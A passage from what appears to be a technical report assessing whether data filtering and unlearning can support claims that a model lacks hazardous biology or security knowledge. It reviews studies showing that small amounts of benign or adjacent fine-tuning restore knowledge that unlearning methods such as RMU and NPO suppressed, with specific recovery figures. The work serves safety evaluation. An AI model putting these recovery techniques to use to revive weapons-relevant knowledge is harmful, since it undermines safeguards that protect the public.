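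That argument works only if someone can tell hazardous documents from harmless ones, if hazardous documents are the only source of hazardous knowledge, and if the model can't infer the missing facts from the rest of its training data. The best tests of these conditions use models whose developers removed a topic from the training data before pretraining. Any knowledge of the topic that such a model still shows must have come from harmless material or from hazardous documents the filter missed.

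### Telling the documents apart

Biology papers are hard to sort by hazard because the hazard-related papers that researchers work with are ordinary publications. O'Brien and colleagues built their filter from papers that Li and colleagues had already sorted into 24,453 on hazard-related biology and 66,360 on general biology. Both groups come from PubMed, so they differ in topic, not secrecy. In a test that included ordinary web pages, the filter's keyword list caught 98% of the hazard-related documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazard-related. The list contains terms such as "bioinformatics" and "memory B cells", which appear throughout harmless biology. A developer who checks a new corpus this way can say that it contains few documents like the ones used to build the filter, but not that it contains nothing hazardous.

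The sorting looks easier for proteins, since public databases record which organism each one comes from. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) used those records to remove viral proteins from the training data of a family of models in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. A protein language model is trained on proteins written as strings of letters, one for each amino acid, and learns to fill in hidden letters. The models had between 8 million and 3 billion weights, and the full corpus contained about 49.5 million proteins.

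One filter removed every protein with a viral label, which came to 0.9% of the corpus. A wider filter also removed 1.9 million non-viral proteins whose sequences resemble viral ones. Neither filtered model was trained on viral proteins, so the difference between them shows the effect of training on the lookalikes. At 3 billion weights, the narrower filter raised the loss on viral proteins by 0.173, and the wider one raised it by a further 0.086. The lookalikes therefore accounted for about a third of the wider filter's total effect, although a label check would not have flagged any of them. In models with 35 million weights or fewer, removing the lookalikes made no measurable difference.

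Longer training on harmless proteins had a much smaller effect. Over the last third of pretraining, the loss on viral proteins fell by 0.010 in a 650-million-weight model with the wider filter, compared with 0.037 in the unfiltered model. But because the corpus is small, the filtered model was mostly training on proteins it had already seen, so this result doesn't show what a large set of new harmless proteins would have done.

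### Fine-tuning on non-viral mutations

Maiwald and colleagues also tested whether harmless data could restore a more practical skill, predicting the effects of mutations. Laboratories measure these effects by making many variants of a protein, each with one or a few amino acids changed, and recording how well each variant works. The model ranks the variants, and its score is the correlation between its ranking and the measured one, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no correlation. Such predictions help biologists with ordinary protein research, but they could also help someone trying to alter a virus.

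The team took the 3-billion-weight model with the wider filter, fine-tuned it on measurements from 122 non-viral experiments, and tested it on 18 viral ones. They did the same with the unfiltered model. The table gives the average test scores. The unfiltered model's scores are calculated from the gaps the paper reports.

| 3-billion-weight model | Before fine-tuning | After non-viral fine-tuning |
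|---|---|---|
| Filtered | 0.141 | 0.214 |
| Unfiltered | 0.257 | 0.305 |

Fine-tuning without any viral data closed 63% of the gap between the filtered model and the unfiltered model as it was before fine-tuning. But the same fine-tuning also improved the unfiltered model, so the gap between the two models narrowed only from 0.116 to 0.091, or by about a fifth.

The relevant figure depends on the inability claim. If the claim is that the model stays below a fixed level of ability, the full increase from 0.141 to 0.214 matters. All of it counts as d in the safety margin inequality, even though another model also improved. If the claim is that the filtered model helps an attacker less than an unfiltered model would, the smaller figure applies, and most of the filter's benefit survived. A developer could truthfully report either figure, so a reader has to check which claim it supports.

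The unfiltered model gained about two-thirds as much as the filtered model from the same data. The fine-tuning presumably taught both models general patterns in which mutations damage a protein, and these apply to viral proteins because they fold and fail in much the same ways as others. A virologist could use this ability, but it isn't knowledge of any particular virus.

The effect was weaker on 16 other viral experiments, from a benchmark called EVEREST, that were unrelated to anything in the fine-tuning set. On these, the filtered model closed 33% of the gap to the original unfiltered model. Including 13 viral experiments in the large, otherwise non-viral fine-tuning set raised that share to 51%, and the share on the first set of tests from 63% to 82%.

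These results are limited evidence about what happens when the hospital in the earlier example, or anyone else, adds raw text. The team fine-tuned on labelled measurements of the property they were testing, not on new unlabelled non-viral sequences. They also pretrained only one model of each kind, so some of the gap between the filtered and unfiltered models could be chance.

### From one viral family to another

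In the same study, however, Maiwald and colleagues also trained 650-million-weight models without the viral families that infect humans, or without those that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, such as animals, plants and fungi). The loss rose on the removed families and barely changed on the kept ones. It did seem to rise on some kept families, but mostly those with few test sequences, where the estimates are noisy. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that their models needed data from a family to become good at it, and they find this encouraging for proposals to restrict access to data on particular pathogens.

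The stable scores on the kept families are limited evidence, because those families still had their own sequences in the training data, which could make up for any help they had been getting from the removed ones. The results on the removed families are stronger evidence, since the models did worse on them despite having seen plenty of other viruses. Those other viruses still helped somewhat. On proteins from human-infecting viruses, removing all viruses and their lookalikes from the training data led to a loss 0.098 higher than removing only the human-infecting families. Filtering raised the loss on these proteins by around 0.4 in total, so relatives seem to account for roughly a quarter of the increase.

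The mutation result and the family result conflict less than they seem to, because they measure different abilities. Filling in hidden letters depends on patterns specific to a family, while ranking mutations also depends on how proteins behave in general. Maiwald and colleagues found some support for this in the mutation tests. At the two largest sizes, filtering hurt predictions of viral fitness (how well a variant functions or grows) more than predictions of stability (whether the protein holds its shape). One would expect a model to learn about stability from non-viral proteins. But only 6 of the viral tests in the main benchmark measure stability, while 21 measure fitness, and the two groups cover different proteins.

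In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) tested how closely related viruses must be for training on some to improve a model's predictions of another. They used the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2, a DNA model whose developers had excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes from its pretraining data. After fine-tuning on all but one species of a viral genus, the model soon predicted the missing species about as well as it predicted harmless DNA from its pretraining. They then fine-tuned it on all but one genus of a viral family. Among papillomaviruses, the model's perplexity (the exponential of the loss) on the missing genus fell by about 20% but stayed above the level for harmless DNA. Among herpesviruses, it did not fall significantly, even after much more training.

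For sequence data, a list of excluded species is weak evidence of what a model can do if the added data contain their close relatives. Excluding a whole family is a better safeguard. Biologists define these groups by ancestry, so a developer can look up how closely an added virus is related to an excluded one, but there is no comparable family tree for documents about biology or computer security.

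Wei and colleagues also report that the filtered model may have held relevant information before any fine-tuning. They trained a linear probe, a simple statistical model, on Evo 2's internal activations, and it predicted mutation effects and virulence about as well as a model trained without the filter. Evo 2 may have learned something from the harmless genomes that applies to viruses. But the probe was trained on thousands of measured viral mutations, which may explain part of its success. The comparison model for mutations, ESM-2, is also a weak one, since Maiwald and colleagues describe it as relatively poor on viral proteins.

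### Biology text that is wrong

It's harder to tell what a language model will learn from a document when the document is prose. For example, false biology papers often raised the test scores of O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models. The team had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, rewrite the hazard-related papers in two ways. One version contained errors that a non-expert wouldn't notice, and the other changed the text radically and kept returning to high-school cell biology. They mixed these papers into the final phase of pretraining because they thought a model trained on false information would be harder to retrain than one that only lacked the knowledge.

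The false papers brought no clear benefit over filtering alone, except that the models became slightly slower to learn hazard-related knowledge in later fine-tuning, at least on multiple-choice questions.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest a second explanation besides the models' exploitation of patterns in the test questions. Each paper was rewritten separately, with no consistent set of false facts across papers, so the rewritten text probably failed to give the models coherent wrong beliefs. This would explain why scores did not fall, but not why they rose, so the exploitation of test patterns must be the main explanation.

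The subtler rewrites had to stay plausible, so they may also have kept much of the original papers' true background. Another possibility is that the models absorbed the vocabulary but discounted the claims. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) describes earlier findings that language models learn more from sources that the rest of their training data shows to be reliable. Nobody has shown that the filtered models discounted the false claims, but they knew a fair amount of ordinary biology that could have contradicted the false papers.

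Even if the scores rose because of test patterns, O'Brien and colleagues' other results suggest that using those patterns depends on having read about the subject. On the 405 biology questions in WMDP that three other models could answer from the options alone, their unfiltered model scored 73% and the more strictly filtered one scored 49%. On the other 868 questions, the scores were 43% and 35%. In both cases, filtering removed about half of the unfiltered model's advantage over the 25% expected from guessing. A model apparently needs some familiarity with biology to pick out the option that looks right, and text with false facts can provide it.

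General practice with multiple-choice questions helped much less. The team fine-tuned models on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents after removing anything that looked like hazardous biology. Scores on the 868 cleaner questions rose by about two points in both the filtered and unfiltered models.

The wrong-biology result is therefore weak evidence that hazardous knowledge grew. A model that can pick the right one of four answers by its style is little help to someone trying to make a weapon, who has no list of answers to choose from. The result does weaken any claim that rests on the score alone, because added text can raise the score enough to use up the safety margin without teaching the model any hazardous facts.

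### Biology text that a filter approved

O'Brien and colleagues also ran what was effectively a direct test of adjacent data in a language model, although their aim was to learn how strict a filter should be. They pretrained two models identically up to the final phase. For one model, they dropped every document in that phase that contained two or more of their flagged terms. For the other, they kept the flagged documents that a trained classifier then judged harmless, which made up more than 4% of the phase. These documents are about as close to hazardous text as harmless text can be, because they use the hazardous field's vocabulary but, according to the classifier, lack its hazardous content.

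The model with the approved documents averaged 57.9% on four general tests, compared with 55.5% for the stricter model. On hazardous biology the two were nearly equal, averaging 30.4% and 29.9%, while the unfiltered model averaged 39.7%. The hazardous biology average combines two tests. The model with the approved documents scored lower than the stricter model on the cleaned-up multiple-choice questions (34.0% against 35.4%) and higher on the version that scores each answer separately (26.8% against 24.4%). The higher score amounts to about 25 more correct answers out of 1,076, which could be noise.

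This is the best available evidence for the developer's argument. Millions of documents from a field closely related to the hazardous one improved the model but barely raised its knowledge of the hazardous material. When the team fine-tuned the filtered models on text from outside biology (WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles), the models' scores on hazardous biology did not change.

But the models were small, and they scored well below other open models of their size. A more capable model might have learned more from the same documents, especially if it could combine information from several of them.

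### Working out what the data leave out

Removing every document that states a fact doesn't remove the documents that imply it. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) tests whether models can recover a fact from scattered hints, and gives standard laboratory protocols as an example of text that could contain such hints. All the facts in its experiments are harmless.

In one of the paper's five tasks, the researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on statements about how far a place with a code name, such as "City 50337", is from various known cities, all at least 2,000 kilometres away. No single statement is enough to identify the place, but together they show that it is Paris. The researchers then asked the model to name the city, without showing it any of the training statements. Across five hidden cities, it was right 56% of the time on average. It could often pick out the local food too, which requires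 identifying the country first.

Another task used coins that land heads with different probabilities, and the training data showed only individual flips. Telling a 70% coin from an 80% coin with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips, so the models had to combine evidence from many examples. They weren't very accurate in absolute terms, but the probabilities they gave were enough for the researchers to identify the right coin for 22 of 24 fine-tuned GPT-3.5 models and all 8 GPT-4 models. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) sums up the earlier finding as models learning a concept from examples that aren't enough on their own to determine it.

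If models could infer hazardous facts from indirect evidence, filtering the training corpus would be weak evidence that a model lacks them, since no filter can remove every document that bears indirectly on a fact. But the experiments tested a very different case. The dataset for the city task contained only statements about the hidden places, with more than 5,000 for each. The model also already knew a great deal about the answer, so it only had to connect a new name to Paris. A model that has never read a hazardous fact would have to produce knowledge it didn't already have.

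A task with hidden arithmetic rules comes closer. Models given only inputs and outputs could often state the rule, even an unusual one such as adding 883, but they struggled with more complicated rules. Some hazardous facts are experimental results, which a model can't infer from hints or by reasoning about standard protocols.

The researchers concluded that the models of the time were unlikely to show this ability in settings that matter for safety, which would require much more complex reasoning. That judgment is more than two years old and may not last, since GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks they gave to both. They also note that pretraining data contain many irrelevant documents, which could make such inference harder, but are more varied than their special datasets, which could make it easier.

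O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models offer a rough check on real data. Both were trained on a large amount of ordinary biology text, but the more strictly filtered one scored at chance when it had to judge each answer separately. At that size, at least, the model did not reconstruct the missing facts from the rest of the corpus, though a far larger model might be able to.

### Which fields spill over

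The clearest evidence comes from chemistry, where *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on harmless chemistry data can make a model more capable at hazardous chemistry. One paper can't show how general this effect is, but it is enough to defeat a claim that a model still lacks hazardous knowledge if the only support is that the added chemistry data was harmless.

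In biology, whether harmless data raises hazardous ability depends on the kind of ability. Training on approved biology prose barely raised a small language model's scores on hazardous facts. Models trained on viral sequences learned about closely related viruses and much less about distant ones. But training on measurements of mutations in non-viral proteins improved predictions for viral proteins, because much of that skill applies to all proteins.

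O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise scientific knowledge, which a model gets from a small share of its documents, and fails for tendencies such as toxic language, which don't depend on precise facts. This distinction fits most of the evidence above. The ability to predict mutations seems to fall between the two. It takes real knowledge, but much of that knowledge is spread across a whole field, so harmless data can teach a good part of it.

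If the same holds for larger language models, adjacent data will threaten claims about missing skills more than claims about missing facts. That is a problem for the newest inability claims, such as Anthropic's about novel weapons, because they rest on missing judgment, and the studies of filtered models don't measure how added text affects judgment.

For computer security, the question is open because the studies of added security text included no proxy for hazardous knowledge. There is also less reason to expect a clean division between harmless and hazardous knowledge in this field, since finding a software flaw to fix it takes much the same skill as finding one to exploit it.

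## How added data brings back knowledge removed by unlearning

Filtering has to happen before pretraining, so it can't help a developer whose finished model already scores high on WMDP. The usual alternative is unlearning, which trains the finished model further so that it no longer shows certain knowledge. Ideally, the result behaves like a model that never saw the unwanted material. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) added that the knowledge should not return after small amounts of fine-tuning, but acknowledged that unlearning methods often aren't robust.

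In some unlearned models, adding ten passages of general biology restores almost all the removed knowledge. By contrast, a large amount of harmless biology text barely raised the hazardous biology scores of O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models.

### How the main methods work

Unlearning usually needs two sets of text. The forget set covers the topic to remove. For the biology part of WMDP, it contains the papers used to write the test questions. The retain set represents everything the model should keep, and is often WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

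The simplest method, gradient ascent, reverses pretraining by adjusting the weights to make the correct next token in the forget set less likely. The loss has no upper limit, so the model can deteriorate until it produces nonsense. A variant called gradient difference therefore adds ordinary training on the retain set. Negative preference optimization (NPO) compares the model with a frozen copy of the original and weakens its updates on a forget-set passage once that passage is much less likely under the model than under the copy.

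Representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU, is the method that Li and colleagues published alongside WMDP. It works on activations, the numbers that a model computes at each layer as it processes text. Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond forgetting*, write out its objective, which in slightly simplified notation is

L = mean over forget set of ‖h(x) − c·u‖² + α × mean over retain set of ‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖²

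Here x is a passage, h(x) is its activations at one chosen layer, and h₀(x) is the activations of a frozen copy of the original model on the same passage. The vector u is a random direction of length 1 that the developer draws once and keeps fixed. The number c sets how far to push activations in that direction, and α sets the weight on the retain set. Training lowers L, so activations on the unwanted topic move toward c·u while activations on everything else stay close to their original values.

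Suppose a layer had only two activations, with u = (0.6, 0.8) and c = 5, so the target is (3, 4). A virology passage that gives (−1, 2) in the original model contributes 4² + 2² = 20 to the first term. After training, the same passage might give (2.9, 4.1) and contribute only 0.02. A passage about medieval France that gave (1, 3) before training should still give about (1, 3), because any drift would raise the second term. The later layers now receive nearly the same meaningless input for every virology passage and can compute little of use from it.

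RMU does well on the standard tests. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, examined a public RMU version of Zephyr-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights. It scored 29.9% on the biology part of WMDP, compared with 64.4% for the original model and 25% for blind guessing. On MMLU, a general knowledge test covering 57 subjects, it scored only one point lower than the original.

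### Why the knowledge tends to survive

Neither term in the RMU objective depends on whether the virology facts are still in the weights. Scrambling the activations at one layer satisfies the first term, and Dang and colleagues' setup changes only three neighbouring layers, so whatever the other layers encode about virology remains. This knowledge is suppressed, meaning that it is still in the weights but does not show in the model's output. An inability claim is much stronger if the knowledge is absent, meaning that the model never learned it.

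Methods that work on the output have a similar weakness. They lower the probability of each token in the forget set, but leave the associations between tokens largely intact. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) showed this with a harmless example in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*. They had a model memorise lists of common first names in which "Anthony Mark" kept recurring, then unlearned the lists until the model never produced the pair. Next they trained it on the same lists, cut off after "Anthony". The loss on "Mark" fell along with the loss on "Anthony", although "Mark" never appeared in the new text. When the pair had occurred seven times per list, the model produced it in every test after 17 training steps. The model produced the pair in 23% of tests when it had occurred three times per list, and in none when it had occurred once.

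The strength of the original association therefore matters. Text used for continued pretraining on a field contains the first halves of many associations, namely the names of organisms, techniques and software that also appeared next to the removed facts. If the result of the names experiment holds for these associations too, a model could regain some of those facts from text that never states them.

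Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, found that unlearning can also suppress the wrong words. On TOFU, a benchmark of questions and answers about 200 invented authors, they compared the loss on an author's name with the loss on the stock phrasing around it ("The full name of the author is ..."). With more unlearning, a growing share of the damage fell on the stock phrasing rather than the name. Once later training repaired the phrasing, the names came back too.

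*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) offers a theory that fits these results. It treats a model's behaviour as a blend of one component that contains the knowledge and one that does not. Unlearning shifts the blend toward the second component but may leave the first intact, and text on a related topic can shift the blend back without containing any of the removed facts. The paper presents this only as a candidate explanation. It also covers only knowledge acquired in fine-tuning, while hazardous knowledge usually comes from pretraining.

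### Retraining on some of the facts

A low score doesn't show whether knowledge is suppressed or absent, since either can cause it. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) introduces a test that can often distinguish the two. The test is based on a strict definition of removal, in which the unlearned weights U(θ) carry no information about the answer Y, written I(U(θ); Y) = 0. For example, suppose a model once knew that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. Under this definition, unlearning has removed that fact only if the resulting weights would not be predictably different had the true answer been 1949.

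Nobody can measure that quantity directly in a large model, so the researchers approximate it. They take a set of facts that can't be guessed from one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and split it into five groups of 157. They unlearn all five groups, retrain the model on four of them (628 facts), and test it on the fifth. The retraining text contains neither the facts in the fifth group nor any clue to them, so if the model's accuracy on that group recovers, unlearning must have left those facts in the weights.

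They summarise the result as a recovery rate:

recovery rate = (accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining) / (accuracy of the original model after the same retraining)

They applied gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers, mainly to the 8-billion-weight Llama 3, and used three sets of facts from pretraining: dates, general knowledge and a cleaned-up WMDP. The recovery rate was at least 88% whenever unlearning had reduced the model's accuracy on other questions by no more than 5%. More aggressive unlearning did not help much. Even when they applied RMU to the dates so strongly that accuracy on other questions dropped to 25%, retraining brought most of the dates back.

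The numbers are easiest to follow in an experiment where the researchers knew the answer in advance. They taught a model random birthdays for invented people while keeping the second half of its layers frozen, so the first half had to store the birthdays. Then they froze the first half and applied unlearning only to the second. The birthdays were therefore still in the weights, and the test should find them.

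The last column of the table is calculated from the reported scores. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses at random among four options for the rest, its accuracy is k + 0.25 × (1 − k), so k = (accuracy − 0.25) / 0.75.

| Model | Accuracy on the birthdays | Implied share known |
|---|---|---|
| Taught the birthdays | 98% | 97% |
| After unlearning | 35% | 13% |
| After retraining on other birthdays | 83% | 77% |
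| Never taught them, after similar retraining | 31.2% at most | 8% |

The third row shows that the model had kept about four-fifths of the birthdays, although a developer who saw only the second row would conclude that it had forgotten nearly all of them. The fourth row is a control that supports this reading of the third row by showing how much a model can gain from the retraining itself. At least 52 points of the 83% can't be explained that way. The control's 31.2% is probably chance-level accuracy plus some luck, since it is the best score from several runs.

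The control also helps in interpreting recovery rates. A model that had lost all the knowledge would still guess a quarter of the answers correctly. If the original model scored 98%, guessing alone would give a recovery rate of 26%, and the control's score would give 32%. Gradient difference and training on wrong answers gave recovery rates below 35% on ordinary birthdays, which a model had learned in fine-tuning throughout its layers. This suggests that hardly any of the birthdays came back.

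Deeb and Roger see that result as a warning. Facts that a model learns in fine-tuning seem easier to remove than facts from pretraining, so an unlearning method that works on invented facts, which the model learns in fine-tuning, may fail on real ones. This matters because much of the research on unlearning relies on invented facts.

In this test, a high recovery rate is strong evidence that the knowledge was only suppressed, but a low rate doesn't prove that it is absent. If a method hid each fact in a different place in the model, retraining on some facts might not uncover the others. The test also works only for facts that are independent of one another. Deeb and Roger had to clean up WMDP first because it includes questions about skills and several questions that rely on the same information. They acknowledge that the test can't cover a general ability such as coding. No equivalent test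 exists for claims that unlearning removed a skill.

### What different additions bring back

The table lists results from two teams that added small amounts of text to unlearned versions of Zephyr-7B. Łucki and colleagues tested RMU and NPO. Dang and colleagues tested a close relative of RMU that adds a random vector to the original activations instead of replacing them with one, as RMU does. They unlearned biology and security together. Scores are percentages on the biology or cyber part of WMDP.

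| Text added | Test | Study and method | Original | Unlearned | After added text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 passages on the removed biology | Biology | Łucki and colleagues, RMU | 64.4 | 29.9 | 62.4 |
| 5 passages on the removed biology | Biology | Łucki and colleagues, NPO | 64.4 | 29.5 | 47.4 |
| 10 passages of general biology | Biology | Łucki and colleagues, RMU | 64.4 | 29.9 | 61.6 |
| 10 passages of general biology | Biology | Łucki and colleagues, NPO | 64.4 | 29.5 | 52.7 |
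| 5 passages on the removed biology | Biology | Dang and colleagues | 63.9 | 26.8 | 59.0 |
| 5 passages on the removed security topics | Biology | Dang and colleagues | 63.9 | 26.8 | 58.1 |
| 5 passages on the removed security topics | Cyber | Dang and colleagues | 43.3 | 25.3 | 42.3 |
| 5 passages on the removed biology | Cyber | Dang and colleagues | 43.3 | 25.3 | 33.6 |

It is least surprising when added text on the removed topic brings the knowledge back, since any model can relearn a subject by training on text about it. But five passages can't teach a model the answers to hundreds of questions on different subjects, so the model must already have stored those answers.

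General biology text worked nearly as well. Ten passages recovered 92% of the points that RMU had removed, and 1,000 passages restored the full score for every method that Łucki et al. tested. These passages were adjacent data from WMDP's set of general biology papers, which excludes the papers behind the test questions and any that matched certain keywords.

Training on related public text can also restore a model's written answers, which are closer to real use than multiple choice. Hu and colleagues took 15 WMDP questions, found public articles on the same subjects, and had a GPT model write general background paragraphs from them, after checking that none contained a direct answer to a test question. They put 70 WMDP questions to the unlearned model, before and after training it on these paragraphs, without the answer options, and had GPT-4 grade the replies from 1 to 10. The average grade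 was 1.27 after unlearning by gradient ascent and rose to 6.2 after the added training, close to the grade before unlearning. Some of this improvement may be fluency, because gradient ascent had left the model producing garbled text, and a coherent answer would get a better grade even with little hazardous detail.

Added data worked less well against RMU. It easily restored multiple-choice scores but did not get the model to complete sentences on the removed topic. This limits what the table can show, because all its scores come from multiple-choice questions. An unlearned model could climb from 30% to the mid-forties just by regaining the habit of picking the longest option. The last 15 points or so would be harder to gain that way.

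Training on text from one hazardous field can restore unlearned knowledge of another nearly as well as text from that other field does. In Dang and colleagues' tests, five security passages restored 84% of the points lost in biology, while five biology passages restored only 46% of those lost in security. General text from one field also restored knowledge of the other. Biology papers don't teach anyone to find software flaws, so the method had probably diverted both topics in the same way, and undoing the diversion for one largely undid it for the other. A developer who unlearns several fields at once and then adds harmless text in just one of them should therefore retest them all.

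Dang and colleagues also replaced the random direction with one that stands for a concept, such as truthfulness. With truthfulness as the target, adding five biology passages did not raise the biology score. But when they edited the same model's activations directly, without adding any text, its score returned to about 63%. This version of unlearning had made the knowledge harder to recover but had not removed it.

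### Why the studies disagree about unrelated text

Łucki and colleagues report that fine-tuning on unrelated information reverses unlearning, while Dang and colleagues report that fine-tuning on unrelated text "fails to recover the forgotten knowledge". They disagree partly because they use "unrelated" differently. Łucki and colleagues mean the general biology described above, which they considered unrelated because it doesn't contain the answers. Dang and colleagues mean WikiText. Both studies report that fine-tuning on general biology restores the removed knowledge.

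Other reports of recovery from unrelated text have a similar explanation. Yoon and colleagues cite Deeb and Roger as showing that training on chemistry can bring back removed knowledge of business. But Deeb and Roger had unlearned the retraining subjects along with the subject they tested. Their result is another case of two removed fields coming back together, and is weak evidence about the effect of text that nobody tried to unlearn.

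Some of the evidence that unrelated text can restore removed knowledge does hold up. Yoon and colleagues re-examined BLUR, a benchmark on which new text had appeared to restore more the closer it was to the removed topic. The benchmark trained on each set of text for a fixed number of passes, so larger sets produced more weight updates. When Yoon and colleagues gave every set the same number of updates and recorded the best score along the way, related text lost most of its advantage. For a model that had unlearned Harry Potter, even "Lorem ipsum" filler did about as well as passages on the books. The unlearning methods tested were gradient ascent, NPO and variants of them.

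Their TOFU experiment suggests that data worded like the removed knowledge can restore more of it than data on the same subject. They made models unlearn ten invented authors, then trained them either on other facts about those authors or on questions about the names of different authors. These questions shared the wording of the removed ones but none of their content, and they consistently brought back more of the removed names. After a certain amount of gradient ascent, other facts about the same authors restored nothing, while the similar questions restored names within a few updates.

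Fine-tuning on WikiText may have restored nothing because Dang and colleagues had used a different portion of WikiText as the retain set during unlearning. The objective had therefore already trained the model to keep its original activations on this kind of text, so fine-tuning on more of it left little error to correct and little pressure to undo the misdirection. No term in the objective protected general biology, so the unlearning probably disturbed the model's activations there too, and ordinary training on biology would push them back. This would also explain why models unlearned with NPO recovered less than those unlearned with RMU after fine-tuning on general biology, because Łucki and colleagues had included general biology questions in NPO's retain data. But NPO differs from RMU in other ways, and neither team tested this explanation directly.

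If this is right, added text is harmless to an unlearned model only to the extent that it resembles the retain set, and a developer can't judge the risk from the topic alone. Wikipedia articles and a hospital's discharge summaries are both free of weapons knowledge, but a model whose retain set was WikiText would have no protection against the summaries. It would help to compare methods on the same added text, as O'Brien and colleagues did when they used WikiText to compare filtering with circuit breaking, another method that works on activations.

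These experiments also used far less training text than continued pretraining does. Dang and colleagues capped each passage at 1,024 tokens and trained on it three times, so five passages come to at most about 15,000 tokens of training. Foundation-Sec-8B's corpus was more than 300,000 times as large. Dang and colleagues' largest WikiText run, with 1,000 passages, was at most about 3 million tokens. That is too small to establish what a billion tokens of general web text would do, especially since a web crawl also contains some biology and security text.

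When tests use only a little added training, successful recovery is more alarming because it took so little, and failed recovery is only weak evidence that the knowledge is gone. However, more training doesn't always restore more knowledge. In one of Hu and colleagues' tests on invented authors, recovery fell after about 40 steps, and knowledge was harder to restore in a model that had gone through more unlearning.

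### Methods meant to survive further training

Since 2024, researchers have proposed many methods meant to withstand later training. Dang and colleagues list several, including methods that add random noise during unlearning, look for weight settings where small changes do little damage, or train the model against simulated tampering. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) argues that the minor components of a model's representations matter for robustness, and *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) proposes a measure to predict how well an unlearned model will resist relearning.

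Yoon and colleagues based their method, syntactic diversification, on their finding about sentence form. Before unlearning, they had GPT-4o paraphrase the forget questions in many ways so that unlearning would not just suppress one pattern of words. They then trained the unlearned model on the similarly worded questions that had undone ordinary unlearning. After 50 steps of unlearning with the paraphrases, this training brought back none of the removed names, whereas after unlearning with the original questions, the names soon reappeared. The model also kept more of its other knowledge, scoring 0.31 on a combined measure of how well it remembered the remaining authors, compared with 0.16 for ordinary unlearning.

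This result is promising, but the test conditions favoured the method. TOFU uses invented authors, and the model had learned about them in fine-tuning. According to Deeb and Roger, knowledge learned this way is easier to remove. The later training was short and used the kind of text that the method had guarded against. Continued pretraining on a field would include many kinds of sentence and repeat the associations around the removed facts thousands of times.

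RepNoise, an earlier method, adds noise to a model's representations of harmful material to make later fine-tuning difficult. Deeb and Roger tested it more thoroughly by retraining a RepNoise model, supplied by its developers, with a wide range of training settings. The model became as accurate as the original model given the same training. A method can resist the settings its developers tried and fail under others, so the developers had not necessarily tested it badly. Someone who adds data for ordinary commercial reasons will choose settings that suit their own purpose.

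No published test seems to have subjected the newer methods to continued pretraining on the scale of RedSage or Foundation-Sec-8B. A method's resistance to a few hundred fine-tuning steps doesn't show that it would withstand training on billions of tokens. Until someone runs that experiment, these methods are best seen as ways that might make the removed knowledge harder to recover, by an unknown amount.

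### What a claim can say after more training

Suppose the company in the earlier example, whose experts thought that scores on a virology test would become concerning at about 60%, had used RMU on Zephyr-7B and relied on the biology part of WMDP. The original model scores 64.4%, so the company could not claim that it is safe on this measure. The unlearned model scores 29.9%, which leaves a safety margin of 30 points. Ten passages of general biology then add 31.7 points, which brings the score to 61.6%, and the claim fails. The hospital wanted to add two billion tokens of medical journals. Nobody has run that exact experiment, but the company would need a very good reason to expect a smaller effect from so much more text of a similar kind.

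After any further training, the developer should assume that the model can do whatever it could do before unlearning, unless new tests show otherwise. This applies even if the new text is unrelated to the removed topic. The WikiText result is too narrow to justify an exception, since it covers only small amounts of added text and models whose retain set was also WikiText. If a developer unlearned several fields together and then trains the model on new text from one of them, they should reassess the claims about all of them.

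If the retrained model still scores near chance on WMDP, the company can say only that this version did not show the knowledge. To say that the knowledge is absent, it would also have to retrain the model on some of the removed facts, find that the others do not return, and compare the result with a model that never learned the removed facts. Even then, the claim should cover only facts, because the test can't be applied to skills. Deeb and Roger recommend that developers of unlearning methods state whether they aim to remove information or to make it harder to access, and the company should make the same distinction in an inability claim.

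A larger problem is that an inability claim has to hold without any safeguards. If the knowledge is still in the weights and a little ordinary training brings it back, unlearning is itself a safeguard, comparable to training a model to refuse. Łucki and colleagues make much the same comparison, and in their tests a model with only refusal-style training recovered the knowledge about as readily as the unlearned models did. An argument that relies on suppression is therefore closer to a control argument, and the developer has to show that the safeguard still works after each change to the model.

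A company that keeps its weights private can leave unlearning until the end, repeat it after each round of added data, and run the tests again before release. It can also refuse to let customers fine-tune the model, or unlearn and retest each customer's version. With an open-weight model, the company loses all of these options once someone downloads the weights. A hospital that trains its copy further just to improve its medical knowledge has no reason to check whether the unlearned virology knowledge came back.

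## What it takes to restore knowledge filtered out of pretraining

Developers can try to keep knowledge of a topic out of a model's weights by filtering documents about it out of the pretraining data. Because the knowledge is then absent rather than suppressed, later training has to teach it, which should take more tokens and compute than undoing unlearning.

The published experiments mostly support this, but the costs are still small. Among the runs with cost estimates, the most expensive full recovery used less than $80 of computing.

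### How *Deep Ignorance* filtered its data

O'Brien and colleagues built their filter in two stages, with a fast test for most documents and a slower one for the rest. For the fast test, they used a large language model to search 15,231 hazard-related biology papers for scientific terms that rarely appear in ordinary text. They then dropped terms unrelated to biological risk and terms that appeared too often in general biology papers, which left 6,178.

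A document with two or more of these terms went to the second stage, a small classifier trained on about 198,000 labelled documents. Most of the labelled papers were scientific articles, but hazardous facts can also appear in lectures or exam questions, so the team had a model rewrite some papers in those forms. The classifier rejected a document if it estimated that any part had more than about a 1% chance of being hazard-related.

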